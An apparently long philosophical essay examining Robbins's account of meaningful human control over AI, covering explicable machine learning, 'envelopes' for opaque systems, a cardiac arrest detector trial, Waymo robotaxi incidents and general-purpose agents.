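Robbins imagines someone spending millions on software that explains its loan decisions. It rejects one applicant because he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, which are obviously bad reasons. It accepts another because she has little debt relative to her savings and a high income relative to her rent. These look like good reasons, but if the bank knows that, it could have programmed them in from the start. An explanation might also reveal something new, such as a link between eye colour and a disease. Researchers would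 then have to test the link, and if it held, they could add it to a hand-coded program too. In his thesis, Robbins uses a terrorist watch list as the example instead of a loan.

The step from judging reasons to programming them is the weakest. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, points out that people can tell whether someone has identified a cat correctly, or drives well, and whether they did so for the right reasons. Yet nobody has managed to write rules that capture these abilities, which is why researchers turned to machine learning. Babic and colleagues add that people can list the relevant considerations without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and admission test scores but still not know which combination best identifies the most talented students.

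Such a list leaves a lot undecided. Suppose a bank allows three considerations: debt-to-income ratio, savings, and years in the current job. One applicant has a ratio of 45% but savings worth a year's pay. Another has a ratio of 30%, no savings, and a job she started last month. The bank can't tell from the list which of them is more likely to repay, where to put the cut-off, or whether large savings make a high debt harmless. It might be able to learn this from past repayment records, and machine learning is one way to do that.

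Robbins could reply, as he does about eye colour, that once the software has found the weights, the bank can write them down as a formula and use that. This is a good reply when the decision depends on only two or three considerations. The bank could then use machine learning to find the formula and decide on loans without an opaque system, and Babic and colleagues themselves favour simple models where they work. The reply does not help with scans or photographs, where no short formula will work.

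The claim that people must know the acceptable considerations first has another problem, which neither Buijsman nor Babic and colleagues raise. Anyone can reject height as a reason for refusing a loan without having a complete list of good reasons. The same is true in medicine. A pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues revisited in 2015 had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care. A doctor who saw asthma listed as a reason for sending someone home would object at once, even if she could not write a formula for the risk of death.

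However, being able to reject bad reasons is only part of control. If the software put a man on a watch list because of his religion, a reviewer could remove him. But she also needs a good reason to restrict his travel, and if the software listed him because he had changed his SIM card twice and flown through Istanbul, she might not know whether that was good enough. So the catch fails as a general argument against explicable machine learning. It still has some force for watch lists, because people disagree about what counts as a good reason, so an explanation gives them little to check.

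### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The argument so far assumes that an explanation gives the reasons that produced the output. In 2019 Robbins wrote that researchers had made little progress towards finding those reasons and could offer only educated guesses. Babic and colleagues describe two leading methods, both of which build a simpler model after the fact. The first, LIME, takes a single decision, such as refusing a loan to a man called Steve, and builds a linear model that would also have refused him. It then reports that model's weights, which might suggest that Steve would have got the loan with a higher income. But the linear model need only match the original model on Steve's case, so another applicant would get different weights.

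The second method, SHAP, borrows a way of dividing costs from game theory. Suppose a taxi costs $10 if Alice books it alone, $15 if Bob does, and $20 if they share. If Alice books first, Bob adds $10, and if Bob books first, Alice adds $5. Averaging over the two orders gives each person's share:

- Alice: (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = $7.50
- Bob: (15 + 10) ÷ 2 = $12.50

SHAP divides a prediction among the features of a case, as passengers sharing a ride divide the fare. The shares add up to the right total, but they do not show how the model made the prediction.

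Other researchers look inside the model. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, mentions work at the AI company Anthropic to isolate the parts of a network that cause particular behaviour. Changing these parts changes the output, though not always as intended, because the parts of a network interact in ways that are hard to foresee. Buijsman thinks such work could help developers correct mistakes directly, but says nobody can yet properly explain AI systems.

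Researchers have therefore made some progress since 2019, but they are still far from meeting Robbins's standard. It requires an explanation to give all the considerations behind a particular decision, and only those, in a form that a person can judge. A tool that is sometimes wrong can still help developers notice that a model is not working as intended, but it does not give a border official grounds for turning away a particular traveller.

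### Whether explanations improve decisions

Some philosophers argue that explanations are unnecessary if the software is accurate enough, because what matters is good outcomes. Buijsman replies that in high-risk settings a person usually makes the final decision, and accurate advice does not guarantee a good one. In one experiment he cites, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from software that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the software gave a different one. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those whose software was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose software was 75% accurate.

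Explanations might help people decide when to follow software's advice, but the evidence is thin. Buijsman reports that telling people which features mattered most made little or no difference. He argues that these displays hardly count as explanations, since they did not help people predict the software's outputs either. In a few studies, people followed wrong advice less often when given explanations designed for the task. He also argues that people would not bother to explain important decisions to each other if it didn't help. That is plausible, but people can question each other's explanations, so it is weaker evidence that explanations produced by software help.

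Buijsman wants explanations for other reasons. People need them to contest the reasoning behind a decision, correct repeated mistakes and plan their lives. But he thinks the final decision is all that someone must be able to explain, so not everyone has to wait for explicable AI. At one health insurer, software pays the claims it scores highly, and an employee examines the rest without its advice. Another system suggests which tests would reduce the uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctor decides from the results. In both cases, a person can explain an unwelcome decision without mentioning the software.

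This is close to Robbins's view that the decision is what needs an explanation, and it avoids the catch because a person supplies the reasons. An agency could use opaque software in a similar way, to suggest whose records an official should read, as long as the records justify any action. The software would still influence whom officials scrutinize, and scrutiny burdens innocent people even when it leads to no action.

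### Justification without explanation

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model that nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable and justifiable. They distinguish the reasons that move someone to act from the reasons that show the act to be right. An appeal court asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound, not what really moved her. Similarly, they would ask whether software that ranks patients for a kidney transplant distributes the organs fairly. In their extreme example, 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health all rank above 50 black patients in their twenties and in good health, and it is hard to see what could justify that. They also imagine a transparent system that people would trust less once they understood it, because it marks patients down for driving a red sports car.

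They note in a footnote that the comparison with courts has an exception, since it would matter if the judge had taken a bribe. It would surely also matter if she had decided on the basis of race, which is the kind of reason Robbins wants users to be able to detect. Statistics can show that software treats groups differently, but usually not whether race decided one person's case. Justifiability also suits an organ queue better than a watch list. A queue allocates scarce organs, so the overall pattern matters a great deal. A name belongs on a watch list only if the facts about that person support it, and somebody has to find those facts whether or not the software can be trusted in general.

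### The person affected, and the law

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, objects that explanations have purposes other than control. People affected by a decision also need them so that their trust in the process is warranted. An applicant may still need an explanation even if she can't judge her debt-to-income ratio from it alone. But Robbins accepts that she should sometimes get an explanation for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake, so the disagreement is smaller than Cheon suggests.

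A stronger reply to Robbins is that the person affected often knows something the user does not. The applicant may have paid off her debt last month. The man who downloads *Inspire* for his doctoral thesis knows why he does it. Giving them the reasons lets them correct the user, which improves the control Robbins cares about. An intelligence agency would answer that explanations would also teach terrorists how to avoid detection, and that is a serious drawback.

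European law gives the explanation to the person affected. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

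Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. The right may therefore have little practical effect before then.

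Both rules partly match Robbins's position, since they apply only to decisions that significantly affect someone. But they also apply only where a machine was involved, so a bank employee who refuses a loan on a hunch owes no explanation under either. Robbins's view is that such a refusal needs an explanation whether a person or a machine makes it. The rules are also of little use against a secret watch list, because both laws exclude national security.

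Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt that machine explanations can serve the legal purposes of giving reasons. They list four such purposes: better decisions, a fair chance to contest them, respect for the people involved, and greater authority for the decision maker. Officials take more care over a decision when they know they will have to justify it, but a requirement to explain puts no such pressure on software. They find that machine explanations serve only the last purpose well, which is dangerous if an explanation is persuasive but wrong. This is a good argument against relying on software-generated explanations. It is weaker against Article 86, which puts the duty to explain on the organisation, because an employee who has to explain a refusal to the applicant still has a reason to take care.

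## Restricting opaque machines to known tasks

In *AI and the path to envelopment*, Robbins (2019) proposes another way to achieve control, which leaves the machine opaque. He argues that people don't need to know how software reaches an output if they know enough about the rest of it and restrict its use accordingly. The paper appeared in print in 2020, and an adapted version became the sixth chapter of his thesis.

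### Envelopes

In robotics, an envelope is the space within a robot's reach. Floridi borrowed the word to explain why some simple machines work well. A dishwasher cleans plates because someone built a closed box that suits its limited abilities. A humanoid robot at the sink would have to cope with whatever it found there, and might mistake a tablet computer for a plate or scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush. Its owner also wouldn't know exactly what to expect, since "wash the dishes" could include collecting cups from around the house or sweeping up a broken glass.

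Floridi uses envelopes to explain when machines succeed, whereas Robbins uses them to judge when machines are acceptable. Robbins argues that people should not use a machine if they cannot build the envelope it needs, even if cost is the only obstacle. He adds that an envelope can itself be unacceptable. For example, a country that rebuilt its roads for driverless cars might neglect the roads of people who could not afford them. He therefore wants people to work out what envelope a machine needs before they release the machine.

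That requires five kinds of knowledge. In his thesis, Robbins illustrates them with software that looks for weapons in airport baggage:

| What people must know | What it means | The baggage scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples the software learned from | X-ray images of bags with weapons in them |
| Inputs | The combined data from all its sensors and feeds | An X-ray scan of a bag |
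| Outputs | Everything the machine can do | "Weapon" or "no weapon" |
| Function | What the machine is for | Finding weapons |
| Boundaries | The situations in which people expect it to work | A security checkpoint |

Robbins supplies the first four entries for the scanner, and the checkpoint is the obvious boundary. Function and outputs are easy to confuse. A driverless car's function is to get from one place to another, but its outputs are every turn, swerve and stop on the way. Software that looks for money laundering in one bank's transactions has narrow boundaries. If it also scans customers' emails and their faces on CCTV, its boundaries are wide, and an official can hardly control what its alerts are based on. An agency that buys phone-monitoring software whose training data covers al-Qaeda and Islamic State should hesitate before using it on far-right groups.

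People can restrict a machine's inputs, its outputs or the place where it is used, as long as one of these restrictions is tight enough to prevent serious harm. An app that advises people whether to wear a jacket can take in any data, because its worst possible output is bad advice about a jacket. A machine that blows up roadside bombs is dangerous, and its users may know almost nothing about how it works, but they can use it where nobody is nearby.

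The scanner is a harder case, since a missed weapon could kill people. It is acceptable largely because people can check it. An officer can open a bag the scanner flags, and testers can send through bags with hidden weapons to see how many it misses. Robbins says we can measure how well enveloped machines work, and this seems to be a stronger justification for the scanner than the list of five.

He contrasts it with software that reads social media posts to find people at risk of radicalisation. In the earlier paper, his example is a hospital robot that decides which patients need treatment first. He admits that either machine might do better than people, but thinks it "next to impossible" to show this, especially before the machine is in use. He is probably right about radicalisation, because there is no agreed result to check the software against. He is too pessimistic about the hospital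 robot, because a hospital could record its rankings without showing them to staff and later compare them with what happened to the patients. Researchers in Copenhagen used a similar method to test a machine that Robbins approves of.

### The cardiac arrest detector

Corti, the software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping, is Robbins's main example of an enveloped machine in a dangerous setting. He works through the four possible results:

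| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The alert may help to save a life | An ambulance may go out for nothing |
| No alert | The result is the same as without the software | The call is unaffected |

Robbins reports that the software detects cardiac arrests an average of 30 seconds faster than human operators, with 93% accuracy compared to their 73%. These percentages are presumably recall, since accuracy is not very informative for events as rare as cardiac arrests.

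In his chapter on explicability, Robbins says that this software cannot cause harm, but adds that this would be very hard to establish for any particular system. His table of results includes a harm, the needless ambulance, and in the later chapter he leaves people to decide whether the risk is worth taking. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that false alerts may divert resources from other patients who urgently need them.

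In a footnote, Robbins reports a different worry raised by his supervisor, Miller. Operators might come to think there is no cardiac arrest unless the software detects one, and so miss cases they would once have recognised. If that happened, operators would do worse when the software gave no alert than they would without it, and the bottom left entry in the table would be wrong.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a detector of this kind in a randomised trial. Over 16 months, it analysed 169,049 calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service. Each time it flagged a suspected cardiac arrest, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the 318 confirmed cardiac arrests with an alert and 90.5% of the 336 without one. The difference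 was not statistically significant, and the alerts did not help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests any faster.

The software itself detected 85.0% of all cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, whereas the dispatchers were right 55.8% of the time when they suspected a cardiac arrest. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra case recognised, a trade-off that may well be worth making.

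The trial cannot settle Miller's worry, because it randomised only calls on which the software raised an alert. Dispatchers in both groups also knew that the software might be listening, so any complacency would have affected both. The trial found the opposite problem, that dispatchers made too little use of the alerts. They missed 22 cardiac arrests that the software had flagged to them. Four out of five alerts were false, and none came with an explanation. Hildt suggests that both may have been reasons, but notes that nobody has studied this.

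So the detector can cause harm, but its use is defensible because the risk is low and researchers can measure it. Still, the trial gives little reason to expect it to save lives until dispatchers respond to it differently.

### What an envelope leaves open

Robbins admits that an envelope does not make a machine's function ethical. People could know all five things about a machine that designs a superbug. An envelope also does not make a machine effective, although testers at least know what to measure when the function is clear. And people may have full control of a technology that still makes society worse. His example is guns, which work predictably and do what their owners want but kill far too many people in the United States.

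Robbins finds it harder to say where a machine begins and ends. A driverless car contains many pieces of software, and one that counts the passengers from a camera image may have a good envelope. He answers that passengers experience the turns and stops of the whole car, so the whole car needs an envelope. The carmaker, as the user of each component, must also know its inputs, outputs, function and boundaries. This answer is sensible for a car, but it depends on someone being able to say what the finished product is for.

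### Armed, or a legitimate target?

The thesis ends with four conditions that Robbins considers necessary for meaningful human control in counter-terrorism:

1. Developers train the software on data that someone collected in keeping with liberal democratic values.
2. The people whom the state protects help to legitimise the tasks it gives to AI, which requires the state to be open about them.
3. Nobody delegates outputs that require an explanation.
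4. The software has an envelope.

The third condition follows from his catch-22, and he concedes that it "simply kicks the can down the road", because someone must still say which outputs require an explanation. He hypothesises that evaluative outputs with morally significant consequences do, such as a judgement that the state should watch, detain or shoot someone. He argues against using machines to determine how the world morally ought to be when nobody knows which considerations they rely on. A state that allowed this would lose control over moral decision-making itself, as well as over the particular case.

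In Robbins's example of a better division of labour, an army uses software that searches images for groups of people carrying weapons, instead of a weapon that chooses its own targets. A person can check in the same images that a group is armed, and must then decide whether it is a legitimate target.

One way to draw the line is to ask whether two people who disagree about what to do could still agree on whether the output is correct. A general and a pacifist can agree that a man in a photograph is holding a rifle, but to agree that he is a legitimate target, they would first have to settle whether he is a fighter or a farmer and what the law and morality of war permit. The label "high risk" falls somewhere in between. A statistician can check how many people with that label went on to commit a crime, but nobody can check whether the label was right for a man whom the state locked up because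 of it.

Robbins's rule also has to cover how people use an output, not only how it is worded. If officers attack everyone the software labels "armed", the label is in effect a decision to attack, and farmers carrying rifles will be killed.

The hypothesis also has difficulty with actions. Robbins includes shooting someone on his list, presumably because it treats the victim as someone who ought to be shot. But a car that swerves to avoid a child also acts as if it ought to swerve, and lives depend on that too. The hypothesis therefore rules out both driverless cars and autonomous weapons if actions count as evaluative outputs, and neither if they don't.

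Robbins returned to the subject in an article in *AI and Ethics*, which his institute in Bonn, CASSIS, announced in *The many meanings of meaningful human control* (2023). He kept the envelope and the objection to machines that make value judgements, but he now asks who needs control, and over what, rather than looking for a single set of conditions for control. Designers choose what to build and which data to use, operators need enough information to overrule an output, and governments can ban some uses. The people affected also need some control. For example, when Robbins cycles through the city, he looks drivers in the eye to make sure they have seen him, which he cannot do with a driverless car.

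He also became less certain about evaluative outputs. In the article, he says there is no obvious answer yet to which outputs people should delegate, but that outputs should at least be verifiable. At the same time, he extends his concern from detention and killing to software that helps a film studio choose which films to fund or recommends groceries. This wider concern is hard to turn into a rule because it would cover almost any recommendation. Verifiability is more useful because it explains why the baggage scanner and the mole classifier are acceptable and a label such as "suspicious" is not, without anyone having to decide which words are evaluative.

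Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, allocate tasks by risk. They would let AI do low-risk work such as data entry alone, require human supervision for content moderation, and leave the final decision to people for surgical robots and autonomous weapons. Under their rule, software could recommend a target as long as an officer made the decision. Robbins would not allow the recommendation, because an officer who does not know the reasons for it has no basis for rejecting it, and so approval is likely to be a formality.

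### Driverless cars

Robbins judged driverless cars unacceptable after AI-operated cars killed a passenger and a pedestrian in 2018. A proper envelope for them would exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and would include signs and road markings that send signals to the cars. He accepted that this would rule out Tesla's Autopilot. He also rejected the defence that such cars save lives overall, arguing that no calculation removes the disturbing idea that a car may hit someone for reasons nobody knows.

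Eight years later, Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injury than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

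They did this on streets full of pedestrians and human drivers, but they do not drive everywhere. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) lists the types of road and the areas where California has allowed its cars to operate. It is the closest thing they have to a written envelope. The state can change these limits. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, it widened the area in November 2025 from the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose, and the city of Los Angeles and little of its surroundings.

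Restricting a car to a service area does not control what it meets there. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that in April 2026 a Waymo car without passengers detected a flooded stretch of road and drove on at a lower speed, which led to a recall. The same month, several Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones. According to a recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars may have failed to recognise the zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards.

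Waymo paused its freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company told Sataua that nobody was hurt in these incidents.

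Robbins could say that he warned about this. The cars met inputs that their makers had not prepared them for, and did so again after the makers thought they had solved the problem. The safety figures may also be weak evidence about freeways. Waymo began to offer freeway rides in California only in November 2025, and it allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software, so past miles are an uncertain guide to the safety of the cars now on the road.

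The case against Robbins's rule is that it would have kept these cars off the streets, and more people would have been hurt. The rule is also hard to reconcile with his other judgements. He accepts an opaque mole classifier because it outperforms dermatologists, and a car that injures far fewer people than human drivers do can be defended in the same way. A doctor can check a mole with a biopsy before acting, but nobody can check a swerve before the car makes it. That is a reason to demand much better evidence for the car, and 270 million miles of driving provide a great deal of it.

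The record is therefore evidence against his claim that a driverless car without a complete envelope is unacceptable. It supports a weaker claim, that a company may use a machine where its measured performance is good, provided a regulator can withdraw it from places where it fails. California did this when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving on city streets. Unlike the envelope Robbins had in mind, this one depends on learning from failures, which may injure people.

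### General-purpose models

Robbins recognised that his test would exclude general AI, which would perform many tasks, produce many kinds of output and accept unlimited inputs. He did not think this a serious objection, because such a machine was "not even on the horizon". He compared discussing its ethics to discussing the ethics of eating unicorn meat, and noted that robots had only just learned to open doors. He called general AI a "non-starter" in the conclusion of his thesis.

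General-purpose models that accept almost any text or image and act as agents are now widely used. Whether or not they count as general AI in Robbins's sense, they fail his test for the reasons he gave. Their training data are too vast for anyone to survey, and their function is whatever the user asks for. He had already objected to a much simpler assistant, Amazon's Echo, which in 2018 recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The Echo's slogan was "just ask", and to find out what it could do, people had to consult lists that needed updating whenever the software changed.

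The best argument for excluding these models is that an agent combines unlimited inputs with outputs that can do harm. An agent that can send messages, spend money and delete files may do any of these things in response to a document its developers never imagined. Tests cover only a sample of such cases. In his thesis, Robbins imagines a digital assistant for intelligence analysts that might respond to a simple search by starting an evaluation that puts someone on a no-fly list. An analyst who does not know that a search can have this effect cannot use the assistant responsibly.

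However, people can put an envelope around one use of a model even if they cannot put one around the model itself. A company can run a general model as a translator, with no access to other systems, and have someone who knows both languages check the result. Robbins's answer about composite machines supports this, since he judges the product people use. His jacket app also shows that unlimited inputs are acceptable when the outputs are harmless. A model that drafts a letter for someone to read comes much closer to meeting that condition than one that sends the letter. Excluding both would prevent dangerous uses but also deprive people of many harmless ones.

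His test is therefore too blunt for judging general-purpose models but useful for deciding what to let them do. Developers cannot list every input, but they can decide whether an agent may make payments and whether a person must approve each one.

European law also relies partly on learning from failures. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. These reports can reveal dangers that nobody foresaw, but only after something has gone wrong.

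Limiting what an agent can do will not keep it from making value judgements. The baggage scanner can only answer "weapon" or "no weapon", whereas an analyst can ask a general-purpose model whether the men in a photograph are armed and then whether they are a legitimate target. The model may answer both with equal fluency, but the analyst can check only the first answer against the photograph. An agency that wanted to follow Robbins would have to restrict what people can ask the machine as well as what the machine can do.
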